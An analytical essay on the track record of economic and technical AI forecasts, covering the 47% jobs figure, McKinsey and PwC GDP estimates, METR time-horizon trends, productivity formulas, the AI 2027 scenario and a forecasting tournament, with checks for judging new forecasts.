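In September 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the first in a series of issue papers. The ITU's name is on the cover, and its secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, wrote in the foreword that "we have prepared this paper". He then thanked the McKinsey Global Institute for preparing the research. The researchers, listed in a footnote, include Jacques Bughin and Jeongmin Seong of McKinsey. According to a disclaimer, the ITU does not endorse their views.

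The ITU paper's estimate of about $13 trillion by 2030 is the one McKinsey published under its own name that year. A report that cited the ITU and McKinsey as separate sources for the figure would be citing the same simulation twice. The paper also relies heavily on McKinsey's other work. Of the ten footnotes in its executive summary that cite other publications, six cite only McKinsey's.

The ITU paper kept McKinsey's hedges, including "could potentially deliver", but a short quotation would still omit that the $13 trillion is a net figure. McKinsey estimated a gross gain of about $20 trillion, then subtracted about $7 trillion for transition costs and other harm, such as lost spending by displaced workers.

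McKinsey's projection that 70% of companies would adopt some form of AI by 2030 refers to companies' share of economic activity, not their number. This is another qualification that even a careful reader of the main text could miss, because it is in a footnote. Official surveys count every firm equally, so their low figures are weaker evidence against the projection than they seem.

### The 3.4-month doubling after the trend had ended

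CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn and Musser studied the cost of training, summarised OpenAI's finding on its website. Its summary is better than most of the retellings above because it specifies that the doubling time was 3.4 months "between 2012 and 2018" and calls the trend unsustainable.

The faster rate was still on the website after April 2023, more than a year after Sevilla and colleagues had published their slower one. It remained roughly right for the early years. CSET had also used it to argue that developers could not go on relying exclusively on more computing power in the next decade, and that argument was more sensitive to the rate.

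Lohn and Musser calculated that one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the cost instead grew 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million, as Epoch AI's later estimate implies, it would reach $30 trillion in late 2032. Part of the difference comes from starting at GPT-3, which was well below the trend line. Growth would become unaffordable either way, but a government deciding whether to invest in computing power or in researchers would have had about six more years.

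### Many figures from 70 judgements

Business Insider's report on Carney's speech listed three estimates together: the Bank of England's 15 million jobs, the World Economic Forum's 5 million by 2020, and a finding by Citi and Oxford University that 57% of jobs in the OECD's mostly rich member countries were at risk. The Bank's and the Forum's figures cannot have measured the same thing, because the Bank's figure for Britain alone was three times the Forum's for the world's major economies. The Bank's estimate also used a method from Oxford, so it was not independent of the Citi and Oxford finding.

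The OECD's 9% and 14% are not the only well-known figures that go back to the 70 occupations labelled in Oxford.

| Figure | Usual credit | What it took from the 2013 study |
|---|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs | Frey and Osborne | The labels and the model trained on them |
| 9% of US jobs | OECD | The probabilities, spread across individual workers |
| 14% of jobs in 32 countries | OECD | The labels |
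| 38% of US jobs by 2030 | PwC | The probabilities, matched to a survey of workers |
| 15 million UK jobs | Bank of England | The method |
| Two thirds of jobs in developing countries | World Bank | The analysis, combined with other data |

Osborne and Frey had published their data so that others could build on it. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, describes PwC's 38% as closer to the original 47%. Both estimates use the same evidence about machines, so their agreement mostly reflects similar ways of processing it and gives little independent support for the 47%.

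McKinsey's job estimates are more independent of the 2013 study. Its researchers divided 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities and assessed for themselves which ones machines could do. The University of Oxford lists McKinsey among the study's users, but that could mean McKinsey used it as background rather than building a model on its scores.

PwC's GDP estimate also used the same job-automation study. In North America, replacing workers accounts for 5.7 percentage points of the projected 14.5% gain, while AI that helps the remaining workers accounts for 0.8. Most of the rest comes from better products. A policy paper that cites both 47% of jobs at risk and a $15.7 trillion gain is therefore using two figures that depend partly on the same 70 judgements.

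To explain how AI could free up consumers' time, PwC cited Gartner's prediction that AI tools would save half a billion people two hours a day in 2018. That is a billion hours a day, equal to the full-time work of 125 million people. PwC's model did not depend on this prediction, but citing it made the claim about free time sound better supported than it was.

### Why officials used the numbers

According to Oxford's submission, the study succeeded partly because Frey and Osborne were the first to quantify how recent advances in machine learning and robotics might affect employment, which gave policymakers "quantitative, actionable information". A minister can put 47% in a speech much more easily than a discussion of which skills are hard to automate. The number also looks more settled than the judgements behind it, because it comes with a model and a ranking of 702 occupations.

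The estimate was also easy to reproduce for other countries, because the scores were freely available and anyone with a country's employment figures by occupation could calculate a national version. The World Trade Organization noted in 2017 that consultancies and academics had done so for European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Each version gave local newspapers a new figure and a local institution to credit, but contained no new evidence about what machines could do.

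Estimates of AI's benefits also suit governments because they make AI look like a contest between countries, which is a natural argument for a national AI strategy. PwC assigned almost 70% of the gain to China and North America. The ITU paper suggests that leading countries could gain 20% to 25%, compared with 5% to 15% for developing countries, and that many rich countries "may have no choice but to push AI". The estimates suit consultancies too, and PwC wrote openly that it was using its findings to help clients.

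Corrections did little to slow the spread. Coelli and Borland complained in October 2019 that headlines had almost entirely lost the distinction between what was feasible and what would happen. They counted more than 4,300 citations of the study, and Oxford counted 7,625 by August 2020. Some of those citations are surely critical, and the two counts may cover different versions of the paper, but it was clearly still attracting interest.

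The American Action Forum described the research as suggesting that the number of jobs "will decline by some 9 to 47 percent", even though it advised policymakers to be cautious and quoted Frey and Osborne's denial that they had made a prediction.

Most retellings of the 47% figure left out a baseline. In 2018, around 3.5% to 4% of US workers left a job every month, while 47% of jobs spread over 20 years is about 0.2% a month. The two rates are not equivalent, since most people who leave a job choose to and soon find similar work, but readers need the comparison to judge how unusual the upheaval would be.

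### Which policies depended on the size of the number

Haldane's defence of using such estimates was that governments should think about their response "if only on insurance grounds". This is a good argument, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But how much insurance is worth buying depends on the risk. A programme that covers the whole workforce pays for itself if

share of workers displaced × benefit to each displaced worker > cost per worker.

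If a training scheme costs £100 per worker and is worth £5,000 to each person who loses a job, it breaks even when 2% of workers lose their jobs. It is therefore worthwhile whether the true share is 9% or 47%. If it costs £1,000 per worker, it breaks even at 20%, so it is worthwhile at 47% but not at 9%.

Most of the policies on Oxford's list resemble the cheaper scheme. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers compared the automation scores with wages and concluded that the country needed "a robust training and education agenda". This argument depended on which workers were most exposed, not on the total. The Taylor Review, a 2017 report for the British government, treated automation as something to watch and recommended preparing workers for new kinds of jobs. Germany's labour ministry commissioned a study of what individual employees do, and the ministry's 2016 white paper made training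 a central aim in every scenario it considered. All of these policies would be reasonable even if the true figure were 10%.

In the speech that included the 15 million figure, Haldane advised leaving interest rates unchanged. His reasons were slow wage growth and uncertain global demand, so this advice did not depend on the figure either.

The size of the estimate matters much more for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Olli Kangas, one of the main designers of Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018, cited Frey and Osborne's study, according to the New Statesman. The argument was that such a large change in the labour market would need an equally radical response. If a basic income is meant to support people displaced by machines, nearly half of the money would reach them if they made up 47% of recipients, but only about one eleventh if they made up 9%. There are other arguments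 for a basic income, and a trial with a limited number of people was a sensible way to test the idea before paying for a national scheme. Frey opposes making the payment universal and prefers a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes.

The case for spending to promote AI also depends on the size of the estimate. If a programme costs a country 0.5% of GDP a year and secures a tenth of the national gain from AI, it brings in 1.4% of GDP when AI raises GDP by 14%, well above its cost, but loses money when AI raises GDP by 2%, because it then brings in only 0.2%.

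## How much weight to give current forecasts

The record of the older claims suggests six checks for anyone who meets a new forecast about AI.

| Check | What happened with older claims | Support for the check |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Readers took estimates of potential, such as 47% of jobs or $15.7 trillion, for forecasts | Strong |
| Which input did somebody measure? | PwC used data on software and machinery to stand in for AI, and Andrae and Edler used internet traffic to project electricity use | Strong |
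| What range of rates fits the data? | Modest changes in a growth or efficiency rate altered long projections by factors of ten to thousands | Strong |
| Are the supporting sources independent? | Many job estimates shared 70 judgements from 2013, and a UN agency republished McKinsey's GDP figure | One large case and one small one |
| What lies between ability and effect? | Proving safety delayed robotaxis, while payment rules and other duties kept radiologists in work | Two detailed cases |
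| When is the claim due, and what would count? | Several claims had no date or no usable definition | Strong |

The check on rates has the best support, because compounding guarantees the problem and it caused large errors in the unrelated fields of computing and electricity. The check on independence is statistically sound, but nobody has shown that forecasts with shared inputs turned out worse than others. The check on what lies between ability and effect is based mainly on driving and radiology, though employers' overestimates of how fast they would automate fit the same pattern. These cases give us reason to expect a delay, but little idea of how long it will be.

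### The length of tasks AI can complete

Many current forecasts start from a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length measures difficulty by how long people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

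This horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It used to grow more slowly. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The choice of period matters more than errors in the timing of the human workers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for those errors and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But suppose a forecaster assumes four months and the true figure returns to the older seven. By the formula for compounded error, the projection after two years is too high by a factor of

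2^(24 × (1/4 − 1/7)) ≈ 5.9.

| True doubling time, if the forecaster assumes 4 months | Projection after two years | Projection after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times too low | 32 times too low |
| 4.4 months (10% longer) | 1.5 times too high | 2.6 times too high |
| 7 months (the trend for 2019 to 2025) | 5.9 times too high | 86 times too high |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. After two years of growth from there, the horizon would be 19 working weeks at the faster rate and three weeks at the slower one. After five years, it would be 197 years of full-time work at the faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one.

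The starting level is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that would make each milestone about five months earlier or later. Because this error does not compound, it matters much less over five years than an error in the growth rate.

A steady doubling time can also hide changes in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier stretch is a weaker guide to later progress.

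In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The longest at the time was five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

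The forecast is for the end of December, but it was probably much too low. Much of the error came from using the older seven-month doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, five hours would have grown to nearly 40 over the same period, at the edge of Cotra's range. Even so, the 12-hour result is rough, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. But Cotra, who now works at METR, points out that a project of several months usually consists of many shorter tasks that different people could do in parallel. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore manage far larger projects, or it might fail to divide them into smaller tasks. In either case, a projected horizon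 of 197 years has no clear meaning.

### What a slowdown in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's trend if companies could not keep expanding their computing power so quickly. They assumed that a model's horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve only as fast as companies expand the computing they use for experiments. Since horizons and computing had both grown at steady rates, it follows that

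future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth ÷ past compute growth,

with growth measured in doublings per year. If compute growth halved, a doubling time of four months would become eight.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. Under these projections, AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress would have to happen after the slowdown.

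The 2029 date assumes the old seven-month doubling time. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is five doublings from the five-hour horizon of late 2025. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would reach one month by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only the milestones for tasks longer than a month.

To test their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with training compute at similar rates in both families, although growth levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They did not consider this decisive. Their most disputable assumption is that extra research labour, from people or AI, would not make algorithms improve faster.

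Epoch AI gives a reason to expect the slowdown. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next therefore have to wait longer each time. If OpenAI's computing kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2 times a year, the company would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

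The size of this effect is uncertain. Such projects typically take one to two years, but xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the added delay could be much shorter than its main estimate. The argument also concerns a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of that total.

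These arguments are not fully independent, since Whitfill and colleagues cite Epoch AI's work as a reason to expect a slowdown. But Whitfill and colleagues took their spending path from OpenAI, and the equipment shortages that the IEA describes are separate evidence of physical limits. A planner could reasonably use METR's trend for 2027, allowing for a severalfold error. For 2031, the possible error is so large that the trend indicates little more than the direction of change.

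### One formula and very different growth forecasts

In 2024 two teams of economists used the same formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got 0.66%, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, got about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the formula:

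The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of GDP from tasks AI can affect, multiplied by the share of those tasks worth automating, the average cost saving, and labour's share of costs.

The last term is there because the saving applies only to labour costs. With Acemoglu's inputs, the result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%.

With those of Aghion and Bunel, it is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8%.

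Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher than Acemoglu's by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about ten. They disagree most about how much of the economy AI can affect. Changing only that input to Aghion and Bunel's 60% would raise Acemoglu's result to 2.0%.

None of these inputs directly measures how AI will affect the whole economy. Acemoglu's 23%, for instance, comes from research on computer vision, which covers only a small part of what language models do. The share of tasks worth automating should also rise as AI gets cheaper, so even an accurate figure for 2024 could be too low for 2034.

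*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030. Its inputs fit a similar formula, but it measures savings as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so a value of 0.80 means that a task becomes 55% cheaper.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
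|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share automated | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain from the formula | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.72% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The extreme scenario gives 20 times the gain of the modest one, though none of its inputs is more than three times as high. The inputs could easily all be wrong in the same direction. If AI proves more capable than expected, for example, it will probably affect more tasks, be worth using on more of them and save more on each.

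PwC's new projection has a similarly wide range. In 2025 it projected that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world GDP by 2035, but its two other scenarios give 8 points and 1 point. In its 2017 projection, even the lowest alternative was more than two thirds of the headline figure. The new range shows the uncertainty much better, although a headline with "up to 15" gives only the top of it. The largest projected gain is close to the earlier 14%, but it is projected for five years later.

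A GDP gain can exceed the TFP gain behind it, because higher productivity encourages companies to invest more. Economists often estimate the long-run GDP gain by dividing the TFP gain by labour's share of income. This gives about 1.2% for Acemoglu and 12% for Aghion and Bunel, so PwC's scenarios cover nearly the whole range between the two estimates.

Other estimates do not settle the disagreement. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) projects a gain of only 1.5% in productivity and GDP by 2035. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technological revolutions and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 8% to 14% over a decade. This method avoids the formula's uncertain inputs but assumes that AI will resemble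 those earlier technologies.

Current productivity data are also consistent with a wide range of forecasts. If generative AI has already raised US labour productivity by 1.3%, the upper estimate from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of workers, then Acemoglu's figure for the whole decade is probably too low. A finance ministry could reasonably plan for a gain of a few percent by the mid-2030s and check that its budget would still work with a gain of 1%, but it should not count on 15%.

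Economists seem to expect much of the potential gain to arrive slowly. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey in which they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their GDP forecasts barely rose above recent trends. Many expected companies to adopt the technology slowly, as they had with electricity and personal computers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports another of their reasons, which is that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The distinction between what AI can do and what effect it has therefore applies to a whole economy too, and the history of electricity supports it more strongly than driving and radiology alone could.

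### When AI will automate AI research

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerating sharply. Because it gives dates for events, readers can score it before the scenario ends, but the results depend on what they measure.

In August 2025, AI progress seemed slower than the scenario had projected. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of only 25 minutes at 80% reliability. Another commenter noted that the scenario's faster curve reached four hours by the end of that year. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, was 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of August.

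By November 2026, some readers had reached the opposite conclusion. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

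Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions. An independent evaluator's judgement deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than data that other researchers can reanalyse.

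Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those the companies reported. Naam estimated the longest time horizon on METR's scale in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

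This comparison has weaknesses. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from scores on other tests, and some tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible for anyone. The choice of 80% reliability also makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At 50% reliability, the horizon in OpenAI's work would therefore be a few hours instead of a few minutes.

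Even so, METR's description of its tasks gives reason to expect a gap of this kind. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while an employee often relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. If people still have to choose what to study, AI can speed up much of the research without automating all of it.

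Anthropic's safety policy contains a more precise milestone than "automating AI research". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, thinks it already has. She adds that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

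That extrapolation requires a further step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will automate research from whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson takes the doubled pace as strong evidence that automation is near. The doubled pace also counts against the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented any such speed-up, though the shortage could still become a limit later.

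The three parts of the forecast therefore deserve different weights. The claim that AI would substantially speed up AI research by 2026 seems to have held at one leading company, although the public evidence is incomplete. It is too early to judge the prediction of full automation in 2027. The claim that superintelligence would quickly follow has the least support, because it assumes that a recent acceleration will continue under conditions nobody has observed.

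### How forecasters did in a tournament

A tournament allows a fairer comparison of forecasters than a handful of famous claims, because everyone answers the same questions before the results are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

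Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

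The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but one general advance in language models could have caused all four surprises. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate within the experts' own fields. A reader who had chosen the superforecasters for their record would have got worse forecasts about AI, the fastest-changing subject here.

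The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. This resembles the older AI record, in which mathematical abilities arrived earlier than predicted and robotaxis later. Climate technology and robotaxis both need equipment, money and permission, while a laboratory can raise a test score on its own. But the tournament had too few resolved questions to establish a general rule.

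Individual forecasters also did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend. This supports starting with a trend and departing from it only for strong reasons. It is weaker support for extending a four-month doubling time, because some of the simple methods' success came on questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities.

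The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. Forecasters with the same record can still disagree completely about whether AI threatens humanity, so past successes are a poor reason to accept someone's date for superintelligence.

### Objections to learning from the old record

People remember 47% and $15.7 trillion because the numbers were striking, so the older claims are not a random sample of forecasts. Striking numbers are also more likely to be wrong. If 100 researchers make unbiased estimates of the same quantity with normally distributed errors, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. A newspaper that reports the highest will mislead its readers, even though the average estimate is about right.

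The sample consists of claims that made headlines, which is less of a problem for readers who mainly see forecasts in headlines. But it cannot be used to estimate how often AI forecasts in general fail. A ministry that commissions its own estimate has no reason to discount it as heavily as a number that became famous because it was large.

Several claims are also not yet due, which distorts the record. By 2026, a forecast for 2020 can be shown to have been too early, as Musk's was, but a forecast for 2050 can only be shown to have been too late, as the one for the Putnam competition was. The failures known so far therefore include too many rash short-term promises and overcautious long-term forecasts, and no moderate forecasts for the 2030s. The results for 2030 will fill part of this gap. Until then, the contrast between fast progress in abilities and slow adoption may partly reflect which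 dates have passed.

The most serious doubt is whether the record of 2018's systems is still relevant if newer AI differs from them in kind. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and people had to plan the changes. AI that does research, writes software and manages projects could remove some of the delays that earlier technologies faced. Epoch AI, for example, accepts that robots and AI-designed projects might shorten the time it takes to build data centres.

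Most of the six checks would still apply. Errors in a doubling time compound whatever the technology, and two reports based on the same data still count as one piece of evidence. The check on ability and effect is more likely to fail, because it relies on past delays by people and institutions. Some of those delays would remain even with much better AI, such as those caused by Medicare's payment rule and by the miles robotaxis must drive to prove their safety.

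But the old record can't set an upper limit on how fast AI might progress. Progress sped up when Garfinkel expected it to slow, and AI solved famous mathematical problems decades before most researchers expected. A range based only on past rates would have missed both outcomes, so a forecaster has to leave some probability for progress faster than that range. The data don't determine exactly how much, and people who agree on every measurement can reasonably choose different amounts.
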